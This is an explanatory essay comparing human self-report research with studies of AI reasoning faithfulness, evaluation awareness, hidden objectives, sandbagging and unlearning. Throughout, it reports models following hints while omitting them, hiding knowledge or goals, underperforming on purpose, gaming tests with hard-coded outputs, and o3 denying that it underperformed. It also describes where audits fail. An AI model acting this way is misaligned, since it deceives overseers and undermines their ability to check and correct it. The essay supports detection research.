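When people explain a choice, they can leave out something that affected it. Psychologists documented this long before language models could explain their answers, and researchers now test models in much the same way. They change one thing about a question, see whether the answer changes, and then check whether the explanation mentions what they changed.

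### Shoppers who chose by position

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best-quality pair from four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it had mattered when the interviewers asked.

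In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name things such as a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the share of students who gave the target answer (Tide, for the detergent question) from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

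Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind such judgments, and that they explain their judgments with general theories about what usually causes what. These theories can also lead people to report influences that did not exist. When a power saw was running outside during a film, 55% of viewers said the noise had lowered at least one of their ratings, but it had no detectable effect on the ratings.

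The main objection, which Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller raised in 1978, is that the shoppers may have given the right reason. Newell and Shanks (2014) explain how in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. The shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right. Suppose they compared each pair with the one before and preferred the newer pair unless it seemed worse. With identical stockings, this rule always leads to the pair on the right. The shoppers would then have decided by quality, and position would only have set the order in which they looked. Similarly, if someone views an apartment each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last, it would be odd to say that Thursday unconsciously influenced her. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) also argues that the experiment tested whether people know the causes of a decision process, not whether they can observe the process itself.

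This is a good objection to the stocking experiment, but it doesn't explain why people blamed a noise that had no effect. The experimenter had apologised for the noise, though, which may have suggested the answer. Newell and Shanks also point to later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could, so people probably have more access to their reasons than Nisbett and Wilson allowed.

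In the detergent experiment, about half of the students who said "Tide" after learning the word pairs would have said it anyway, and nobody can tell which half. Nisbett and Wilson therefore estimated how many students the pairs had influenced by subtracting the number of target answers given without the pairs from the number given with them. If 20 of 100 students give the target answer with the pair and 10 of 100 without it, the pair influenced about ten. If five students say it influenced them, the "awareness ratio" is 5/10, or 50%. The actual ratios ranged from 0 to 244%, so for some words far more people reported being influenced than probably were.

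### Planting a hint

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If it includes everything that influenced the answer, developers can read it to catch a model that is reasoning towards something harmful. Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether it does in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* describes how they compared similar prompts that differed in one biasing feature. The feature changed the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention it.

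Yanda Chen and colleagues turned this into a standard test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to a different option. One hint was a remark that a Stanford professor favours that option. Another was code that appeared to come from the grading system and accepted only that option. If the model switched to the hinted option, the researchers checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

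Some of these switches happen by chance, because a model may answer differently when asked the same question twice. Chen's correction assumes that chance switches land evenly on the available options. With n options, let p be the share of questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, q the share on which it switches to some other option, and m the share on which it switches to the hinted option and mentions the hint. One option was the original answer and one is the hinted answer, which leaves n − 2 for the other switches. Then:

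share of questions on which the hint changed the answer = p − q / (n − 2)

corrected rate of mention = m / [p − q / (n − 2)]

Suppose a model answering 100 four-option questions switches to the hinted option 30 times and to one of the other two options ten times. Chance would account for about five of the 30 switches. If the model mentions the hint in 12 of the 30, the uncorrected rate is 40% and the corrected rate is 12/25, or 48%. Like the awareness ratio, this method corrects the total but doesn't show which individual answers the hint changed.

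### How often models mention the hint

Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning taught a model to exploit hints for reward, it mentioned them less than 2% of the time. The reasoning tended to be longer when it omitted the hint, so brevity does not explain the omissions.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports a similar test of 12 open models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The hint apparently changed the answer in 10,276 cases. A language model that judged the reasoning classified 69.7% of these as acknowledging the hint. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and had little to do with model size. Young also judged the reasoning with a keyword search that passed only unclear cases to a panel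 of three models.

| Hint | Cases | Acknowledged, single judge | Acknowledged, keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes it | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects it | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained it by unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

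Young didn't correct for chance, which matters most for hints that seldom work. Each row comes from 5,976 attempts, so if the models had switched to the hinted option by chance in 2% of them, every row would include about 120 such cases. Removing these would raise the single judge's rate from 35.5% to about 44% for the first hint, but only from 79.4% to about 82% for the last.

The choice of judge matters more. The professor hint has the highest rate under the keyword search and the second lowest under the single judge, largely because the keyword search needed only the word "professor", while the single judge checked whether the answer depended on the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) makes the same distinction. A model can note that the user mentioned an option and later endorse it without recording a decision to follow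 the user.

Published rates for DeepSeek-R1 therefore vary widely. Chen reported 39% and Young 74.8%, while Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found 59%, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason. The studies also used different hints, and Young's were more explicit than Chen's. But *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 replication by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reports that Claude 3 Opus as judge gave R1 a rate close to Chen's, while the newer Claude Opus 4.8 gave a much higher one for the same reasoning.

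In one case where these two judges disagreed, R1 had to say what a hospital should do about an 87-year-old woman who refuses insulin and understands that she will die without it. The hint was grading code that accepted only option B, which was to ask a court to appoint a guardian. In its reasoning, R1 mentioned the code several times, said it shouldn't rely on it, and concluded that the hospital should respect her refusal. It still answered B, and its explanation cited her age and isolation but not the code. Claude Opus 4.8 counted this as acknowledging the hint, because R1 referred to it in the reasoning and gave an answer that followed it. Claude 3 Opus did not, because R1 had argued against using the hint.

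Someone who read only R1's final explanation would see no sign of the hint. Such omissions are common. Using a keyword search, Young found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%.

### Current models and correct hints

Anthropic had said in its system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's testing, that these hint tests no longer worked because its newer models rarely followed hints. The Redwood replication found that all ten Claude models it tested still followed them, though the newer ones did so less often. It also tested 20 models from other developers. OpenAI's newest, the GPT-5.6 models, were among those that followed wrong hints most often, and they rarely mentioned the hints. But OpenAI shows users only a summary of the reasoning, which could have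 left out some mentions.

All 30 models mentioned the hint less often when it was correct than when it was wrong, by a median of 34 percentage points. Part of this gap is an artefact, because a correct hint can only change the answer to a question that the model first got wrong, and models sometimes get such questions right on a second attempt. Chance switches therefore land on the hinted option more often than on the others, and Chen's correction removes too few of them. When the researchers dropped every question that a model got right at least once in five attempts without the hint, the median gap fell to 19 points.

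The remaining gap may arise because a wrong hint conflicts with the model's own working, which gives the model something to comment on. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, saw this at one stage in the training of OLMo 3, a fully open model. After fine-tuning on examples, the model often worked out the correct answer, noticed that the hint disagreed, and wrote that it was giving in to the hint. After further training on preferred and rejected responses, it followed hints less often, but when it did follow one, it was less likely to mention it. Instead, it looked for an argument that led to the hinted answer and presented that argument as its own insight.

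### When omissions matter less

Smith and Miller's objection also applies to language models. *unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* argues that reasoning which omits a hint is often more than an excuse written after the fact. A hint can push the steps of the reasoning towards an answer, and those steps may then produce it, as they mostly did in the model trained to favour Canadian loan applicants. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that any short explanation of a large parallel computation has to leave things out, so an omission may make the explanation incomplete without making it false. This is reasonable, but an incomplete explanation can still mislead someone who is checking for the influence it omits.

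A stronger reply is that models can leave a step out of their written reasoning only if they can do it without writing. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, used this argument in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). A model can take in a hint such as "the answer is A" in one pass through its layers. If the hint is a puzzle too hard to solve that way, the model has to work through it in the written reasoning. METR used maths problems with whole-number answers, which made guessing impractical, and kept only those that a model had failed in all ten attempts. A correct answer therefore almost certainly came from the hint.

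METR found only three responses, out of 21,272 in which the model needed written reasoning to decode the hint, that plausibly neither mentioned the hint nor showed the decoding steps. METR's standard was looser than Chen's, since a model could pass by doing the hint's arithmetic while claiming to have seen the numbers in a dream. When METR required an explicit mention, the models often failed even on complex hints.

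METR then gave a second model the problem and the response without the hint, and asked it whether the solver had used one. The second model detected 99.3% of the cases where the solver had, with false alarms in 3.8% of the others, a d′ of about 4.2. It did nearly as well on simple hints that the reasoning often didn't mention. But the solver could never do the hinted problems without help, and could sometimes do the others, so the second model may have recognized some of the hinted cases by their difficulty. METR also used an unnatural prompt to make the models rely on hints, because they otherwise ignored many of them.

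Dhoot and colleagues tested the same idea on 11 models from six families, using questions that each model could usually answer correctly. They measured how often a model followed a hint without mentioning it, then subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron 3 to 38 for GPT-5.5. For hints that required a calculation, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the complex hints but almost always mentioned them. The experiment doesn't show whether the other models couldn't decode the complex hints or could decode them but didn't use them when they had to do so openly.

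The protection also depends on the model. For hints based on multiplying large numbers, Dhoot and colleagues found that written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's decoding accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. Opus 4.8 could therefore do silently much of the decoding that GPT-5.5 had to write out. Models usually mentioned these hints even when they could have decoded them silently, but they did not have to, and further training could change this.

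### Recognising a test without mentioning it

A model may also recognise that it is being tested without saying so in its reasoning. Developers use tests to predict how a model will behave with real users, and the prediction can fail if the model behaves better when it recognises a test. System cards usually report how often a model's reasoning mentions being tested. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* that this figure can fall either because the model recognises fewer tests or because it mentions fewer of those it recognises.

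In an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured how often two models mentioned being tested and how often they identified a test when asked after the interaction.

| | Mentioned it unprompted | Identified the test when asked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.0% | 12.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3% | 45.5% |

The newer model mentions tests less often unprompted, which alone would suggest that it is less aware of them. It recognizes tests more often when asked, but the question itself may have prompted the recognition, so the second column doesn't show what the model represented during the test. Without a false alarm rate from ordinary conversations, the increase could also partly be because the newer model is more likely to call anything a test.

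Internal measurements do not require asking the model. Researchers have trained probes on pairs of prompts such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator", and then changed models' activations along the directions the probes found. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that pushing OLMo 3 and Qwen3 models towards the "test" side made them mention more often that they were being tested. The direction therefore affects what these models write, in addition to being readable by a probe.

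Its effect on other behaviour is less consistent. Donnelly and colleagues summarise several earlier experiments:

- Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem found in 2025 that changing this representation altered behaviour relevant to safety, but the size and direction of the effect depended on the model.
- Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to write its computer code in a particular style only during tests. Steering it towards "real use" made it do so less.
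- Schoen and colleagues edited the written reasoning instead of the activations. Adding or removing statements about being tested changed how often models took covert actions.
- Knecht and colleagues made similar edits in open reasoning models and found small effects at most.

So some models do use the recognition of a test, but suppressing it doesn't reliably make a model behave worse.

To check whether a probe can detect that a model has recognised a test in a single conversation, researchers need to know when the model has done so. They cannot tell from its silence or by asking it later. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3.5-27B to signal when it recognises a test. They fine-tuned the model on 164,470 invented documents about a family of AI models that add the symbol § to their answers when they believe they are being tested. They then trained it to keep the symbol and any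 talk of tests out of its reasoning. When a prompt told the model that it belonged to this family, it added the symbol to 99.7% of its answers to MMLU, a set of exam questions, and to 14.8% of its answers to real users' messages.

With this signal as the label, none of the ten probes or two newer methods of reading activations tested did consistently better than chance at predicting whether the symbol would appear.

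That could mean that the methods can't detect silent recognition, but the symbol may also stand for something narrower than recognition of being tested. It appeared in only 5.0% of answers to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests used to test safety, even though the original model's reasoning had mentioned being evaluated in 14.0% of them. When the prompt stated that the conversation was an evaluation, the rate rose to 94.3%. The model may have learned to add the symbol when a question looks like an exam or when someone tells it about a test. If so, a probe could correctly detect a more general idea of being tested and still fail to predict the symbol.

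### Injecting a concept and asking about it

Researchers who use hints or tests have to infer what influenced the model. They can avoid this by creating an internal state themselves and asking the model about it. This tests introspection more directly than comparing a model's judgments of grammar with its own probabilities, or asking it to describe behaviour it learned in training.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, Anthropic, 2025) tests whether a model can detect a concept added to its activations. In this method, called concept injection, the experimenter takes a pattern of activations that represents a known concept, such as bread. The experimenter adds this steering vector to the model's activations while it processes text about something else, and asks whether it notices an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, detecting the injection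 about 20% of the time. Detection was most frequent when the concept was injected about two thirds of the way through the network.

As with inattentional blindness, a detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. For a model that detects 20% of injections, d′ is about 1.5 if it also claims to notice something in 1% of control trials, which have no injection, and zero if it does so in 20% of them. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes a replication with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in which the margin between "yes" and "no" depended largely on how the prompt framed the question. Control trials therefore have to use exactly the same wording as injection trials.

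Injecting a vector for bread can also make a model write "bread" without any introspection, just as a vector for risky choices could make a model answer "risk" when asked what it prefers. This doesn't easily explain how the model detects that there was an injection, because the concept of bread has no direct connection with the idea of an injected thought. Detection is therefore better evidence of introspection than naming the concept. But an injection might disturb the model and make it answer yes more often to any question. Experimenters can check for this with unrelated questions whose correct answer is no.

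In 2026, Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald examined another explanation, which they call probability matching. A model steered towards bread assigns a higher probability to text about bread. If the conversation is about something else, the model assigns that text a low probability and could infer from the mismatch that something is wrong, without needing to observe its own internal state.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) repeated the basic finding in an open model, Qwen-32B, with a stricter procedure. The researchers applied the steering vector only while the model processed the first turn of the conversation and removed it before the model answered, so it could affect the answer only through what the model had stored from that turn. They also looked at the scores for possible answers and found signs of detection in Qwen-32B and two larger models, but the signal weakened in the final layers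 of all three. Even with this procedure, the model may have stored a sign that the text was surprising.

Training can make models much more reliable at detecting steering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa (2026) fine-tuned models to detect it with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false alarms. The models also named 71.2% of concepts they hadn't seen in training. The paper takes this as a sign that models have more introspective ability than they normally show. But fine-tuning may have taught them a new skill. The same is possible when researchers train an adapter to make models describe their own behaviour.

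Lindsey acknowledges that concept injection puts models in an unnatural situation. A model that can detect an injected pattern in its activations may still be unable to tell that an ordinary hint changed its answer, since the hint reaches the model through the same text as the question. Researchers could test this by giving hints to models trained to detect injections, using repeated sampling to find the questions where the hint affected the answer, and checking whether the models report being influenced on those questions and not on others.

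## Knowledge that a person or a model withholds

A shopper who doesn't mention an item's position when explaining a choice has probably not noticed its effect, but a suspect who denies knowing what was stolen may be lying. Psychologists have a test for such concealed knowledge that does not rely on what the suspect says. AI researchers have trained models to conceal facts, aims or abilities that the researchers already know about, so that they can measure how often a search finds them.

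### The concealed information test

Suppose a burglar took a watch, and the police have not made this public. An examiner asks a suspect whether the stolen object was a ring, a camera, a watch, a necklace or a laptop, and records the suspect's bodily responses to each option. According to *Effects of Mood on Psychophysiological Detection of Concealed Information*, the usual measures are breathing, heart rate or pulse, and skin conductance, which rises with sweating. Someone who knows about the watch tends to respond more strongly to it than to the other options, while someone who doesn't know has no reason to single it out. This is an implicit test of recognition, whereas the traditional lie detector test tries to detect lying itself.

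With five options, an innocent person should respond most strongly to the true option about a fifth of the time. If responses to different questions are independent, the probability of this happening on all six questions is (1/5)⁶, or 1 in 15,625. The calculation also assumes that the true option doesn't stand out to people who know nothing about the crime. If it drew the strongest response 40% of the time because it was more alarming than the others, the probability would be about 1 in 244.

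Requiring all six would also miss most guilty people. Suppose a guilty person has a 70% chance of responding most strongly to the true option on each question. They would do so on all six only 12% of the time, but on at least four 74% of the time. An innocent person would reach four by luck 1.7% of the time. The number of matches required is a response criterion, and lowering it catches more guilty people but also produces more false alarms.

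In an early experiment by David Lykken, some participants committed a mock crime. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* reports that the test detected 88% of them and misclassified none of the innocent participants. *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test* cites a meta-analysis by Gershon Ben-Shakhar and Eitan Elaad in which such tests identified, on average, 83% of people who had the knowledge and wrongly flagged 4% of those who didn't. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 2.7 and a cautious criterion, with c about 0.4. Ben-Shakhar and Elaad also found that skin conductance separated informed guilty people from uninformed innocent ones by 1.55 standard deviations. If scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal variance, a test with that separation would identify only about 42% of the guilty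 at a false alarm rate of 4%. The test's accuracy therefore seems to depend a good deal on the measure and the study.

The innocent people in that comparison did not know the details of the crime. Real suspects may have learned them from a newspaper, a witness or an earlier interview, and the test detects knowledge regardless of its source. If an innocent person has heard three of the six details and responds to those three as a guilty person would, the chance of at least four matches rises from 1.7% to about 21%. The false alarm rate of 4% therefore applies only if the police have kept the details secret.

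People can also try to defeat the test. *Detecting concealed familiarity using eye movements* describes a version that used eye movements to detect whether people knew a face. The AUC was 0.81 when people only tried to conceal their familiarity, and fell to 0.57, not significantly above chance, when they used countermeasures. But in an earlier version with a short-term memory task, the AUC was 0.96 even with countermeasures. A task that occupies people may leave them less able to control where they look.

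In a concealed information test, the examiner usually has to know the true answer in advance. Wolsink, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *The concealed information test with a continuously moving stimulus*, avoided this requirement by moving a dot across a map. Some of their 81 participants knew the location of a fictional terrorist attack. As the dot passed the location, these participants' breathing was suppressed and their skin conductance rose, and neither happened in the others. An investigator could in principle use such responses to find a place that only the suspect knows. Audits of AI models usually also have to discover what is being concealed, because the auditor doesn't know it in advance.

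### Models trained to keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information and deny having it. One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it. Another follows an instruction written in a code called Base64 without revealing it. The last gives advice suited to a user of one gender, but denies knowing the user's gender. On tasks that required the secret, the models did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompt, which shows that they were using it.

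A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and tried to guess each secret. It was given the type of secret to look for and allowed one guess at the word, one at the gender and five at the coded instruction. In some tests it received only the audited model's responses, and in others it also received internal measurements.

The best methods needed no access to the model's activations. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first few words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and the model continues the text. In another method, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. These methods recovered the coded instruction and the gender more than 90% of the time, but largely failed with the secret word. Training had strongly suppressed that English word, and asking for it in another language worked better.

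The success of prefilling also depended on the exact words. When Cywiński and colleagues tried ten openings for the gender model on a separate set of questions, the success rate ranged from 44.6% to 88.0%, and three of the ten did no better than chance. They then used the best one in the main test. An auditor who didn't know the right answer could not have chosen an opening this way. The coded instruction is also a less convincing example of a secret than the others, because it was in the prompt and the original model could already decode some Base64. To state the instruction, the model may have needed only to decode it on the spot.

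The internal methods also helped the auditor, but less. One, called the logit lens, converts activations from a middle layer into the words the model would predict from them. Another uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, some of which people can interpret. Neither helped much when the auditor directly demanded the secret word. A model can refuse such a demand without using the secret, so the secret may be in the weights but not in the activations at that moment. In an earlier version of the study, internal methods were much more effective at revealing the word, but those models had been trained on little except the secret, which left unrealistically clear traces in their activations.

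Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. On Cywiński's models, these oracles recovered 59% of the coded instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier internal method, and 21% of the secret words, compared with 4%. They often guessed wrong and gave no sign of how confident they were. Karvonen and colleagues also taught several models facts about 100 invented people. The models correctly answered more than 80% of open-ended questions about these people, but oracles for the open models recovered only about 14% of the facts from activations on a person's name. An oracle's failure to find something is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't know it. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can also have blind spots for particular concepts.

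### Audits for hidden behaviour

An auditor who knows that a model is hiding a word has an easier task than one who must find out what, if anything, is wrong with it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the way it was rewarded and to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench*. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single model. The exercise also included no harmless models for comparison, so it doesn't show how often the teams would have reported a hidden objective in a model that had none.

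People can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models and used an AI agent as the auditor. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests or a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Half the models had learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. At first the models often revealed their behaviour when asked, so the researchers used either a milder or a stronger method to train them not to. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with each model and use one other tool. It then made ten guesses, and succeeded if any was right.

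| What the agent could use | Models whose behaviour it identified |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and user messages written by the audited model, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilled replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

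The helper model mattered because it produced many varied inputs. Without the helper model, the agent never tried the text-continuation tool in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available. Steering the activations towards honesty made the agent do worse, because the steered models often reported faults they didn't have.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged across tools, the agent identified 51.3% of behaviours in models that had learned them from documents and then received mild concealment training. It identified 22.2% in models that had learned them from conversations and received stronger concealment training. On those models, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Internal tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, but lowered it slightly on models with the stronger training.

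The agent sometimes missed a behaviour even when a tool revealed it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Other tools helped more. The agent rarely noticed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers by chatting, but when a tool made the audited model write user messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on the models with milder concealment training.

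*AuditBench* scores don't include a false alarm rate either, because every model had something to find. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models. Sandbagging means deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. One team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a secret trigger. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify those two, with access to the models' responses and activations but without training them. It classified only one of the five correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and judged Cedar, one of the two sandbagging models, to be the only one safe to use.

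Cedar was hard to catch because its makers had trained it to imitate a weaker model, so its mistakes looked genuine. Probes for deception gave unusually high scores on Cedar, but the auditors didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them. They had some reason for doubt, because a harmless model that overused double negatives also set off the probes, as its makers had intended.

### Locked abilities and further training

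Taylor's team did somewhat better when it could train the models. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) had given auditors reason to expect this. Greenblatt's team trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then fine-tuned the locked models on good answers, without using the password.

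For programming and mathematics, a single worked answer often restored most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, probably because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full solution. Training on one area of mathematics also unlocked the others. The password is good evidence that the models already had the skill and were not simply learning it afresh. One worked answer also can't teach a model to solve hundreds of different programming problems.

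When the worked answers came from a weaker model, the locked models ended up better than that model but often far below their own hidden level, however many examples they saw. On a task that required explaining errors in code, even good examples didn't restore full performance. The researchers also tried reinforcement learning, which needs only a way to recognise correct answers. It worked if the locked model already got some answers right, but it failed in mathematics when the model was imitating a very weak one and produced too few correct solutions to reward.

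In Taylor's game, fine-tuning on one correct answer from the test restored the full ability of both sandbagging models. The auditors used this to catch Cedar and clear one harmless model, but ran out of time to try it on the other sandbagger's hidden task, so they finished with two of five correct. The method also raised some harmless models' scores, including one that gained ten percentage points on a set of hard science questions, so the auditors kept suspecting it. Nearly every model became almost perfect at noughts and crosses, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could copy the winning moves.

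A rise after training can therefore come from a hidden ability, from new learning or from both. Training raised the score of the second sandbagging model, Oak, by about 35 points on its hidden task, while the password raised it by only 13. Someone without the password might conclude that Oak had been hiding nearly three times as much ability as it was.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning on correct examples as the most widely adopted way to recover capabilities that a model withholds. An internal method now matches it on some models. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) set one component of the activations of 11 password-locked models to a level taken from an honest reference. This recovered 94–101% of the gap between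 locked and honest performance. Performance stayed low until the component passed a threshold, which would explain why earlier attempts to push activations gradually towards honesty had often failed. However, the activation direction needed depended on whether a prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning had caused the sandbagging, so an auditor would have to know or guess the cause.

### Unlearned facts

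Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model by further training, which researchers call unlearning. A model that fails questions afterwards may have lost the facts, or may only have stopped giving them. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal strictly. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949, and let U(θ) be the model's weights after unlearning. The fact is gone only if the weights contain no information about the answer:

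I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Here I is the mutual information, which is zero when learning one thing tells you nothing about the other. In other words, the weights after unlearning would not have been predictably different if the organisation had been founded in 1949.

Nobody can compute this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested it indirectly. They had a model unlearn five sets of facts, retrained it on four of them and tested it on the fifth. The facts were meant to be independent, so that learning when one event happened would not reveal when another did. Success on the fifth set would then mean that the model had kept those facts. They compared the result with the original model after the same retraining:

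recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model / accuracy of the original model

For facts the model had learned in its original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods. Practice with the question format can't explain this, since the original model got the same retraining. The rate slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing among four options is right 25% of the time. If the original model scored 70% and the unlearned one 61.6%, the recovery rate would be 88%, but the unlearned model would have recovered only about 81% of the original's advantage over guessing.

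To check whether a model was learning facts anew rather than recovering them, Deeb and Roger invented random birthdays for random names. After training on four sets of the birthdays, a model that had never seen any of them before scored at most 31.2% on the fifth, only slightly above guessing, so the birthdays were independent. But when the researchers first taught a model the birthdays and then had it unlearn them, two of the three unlearning methods left a recovery rate below 35%, also close to guessing. The control is strongest for the facts that were hardest to recover, because historical dates and exam questions are less clearly independent of one another.

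Another experiment largely closes this gap. The researchers taught a model birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. The information had to still be there, because unlearning had not changed the layers that learned it. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the rest back to 83%.

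Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data, which can't have taught the model the missing facts, could restore nearly all of its earlier performance. In some cases, rephrasing the question or giving five examples in the prompt raised accuracy more than tenfold. Internal measurements can miss such knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out that probes do poorly on models treated with one popular unlearning method, even though carefully written prompts can still get the information out of these models.

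### Concealment outside the laboratory

All these models conceal things because researchers trained them to for a test. Other models have done something similar without such training. Cywiński and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 deliberately underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it. Nobody knows how much a model conceals in cases like this, so it is hard to measure how well a search for concealed knowledge works.

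Withheld knowledge may be harder or easier to find in models that learn to conceal it during ordinary training than in models built to conceal it. It may be harder because a password-locked model can follow one simple rule, and its makers have trained the hidden skill until it is easy to elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of their training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models locked afterwards. Narrow fine-tuning also tends to leave clear traces in the activations, while concealment that emerged over long and varied training might be more spread out. The search may be easier because, as Taylor and colleagues note, a model that works out for itself when to underperform may do so in its written reasoning, where an auditor can read it.

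*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński et al., 2026) studies models that Chinese developers trained to avoid or misrepresent subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The developers intended this concealment, but nobody designed it as a test for auditors. The researchers wrote 90 questions covering more than 1,500 known facts, and chose the questions partly because the models sometimes answered them truthfully.

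Across ten responses to each question, the smaller of two Qwen3 models included 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on examples of honesty on unrelated subjects, it included 73%. The examples contained none of the facts, so the model must already have contained them. Giving the model 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers also worked well, as did having it continue a raw text about a censored and an unbiased AI. Both methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method removed every falsehood.

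Having the model write the user's next message was one of the best methods on Cywiński's models, but it made the censored models less truthful than simply asking them did. A method can therefore look reliable on models built for a test and fail on models that conceal something for another reason. Training on ordinary chat data also helped, so honesty training may have worked partly by disrupting the censorship.

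The models could also judge their own falsehoods. When the researchers showed a model its own response and presented it as another model's, the model classified it as true or false nearly as well as an uncensored model did. Asking a model whether its last response had been inaccurate worked for the larger model, but the smaller one confessed more often after truthful responses than after false ones. Both questions are explicit tests of the same knowledge, but the smaller model's answers were informative only when the question didn't ask for a confession.

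### What a failed search shows

How much an unsuccessful audit should reassure anyone depends on how often the same audit succeeds when there is something to find. Let p be the probability, before the audit, that a model has a hidden behaviour, and s the audit's success rate on models that do. If the audit never raises a false alarm, then:

P(hidden | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)]

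Suppose p is 50%. Finding nothing lowers the probability to about 30% at the 58.0% success rate of the best tool in *AuditBench*, but only to about 44% at the 22.2% average on the hardest models. Repeating the audit helps less than the formula suggests, because a method that can't detect a behaviour will miss it every time. The values of s also come from models built to conceal something, and nobody knows what value to use for a model that came to do so in another way.

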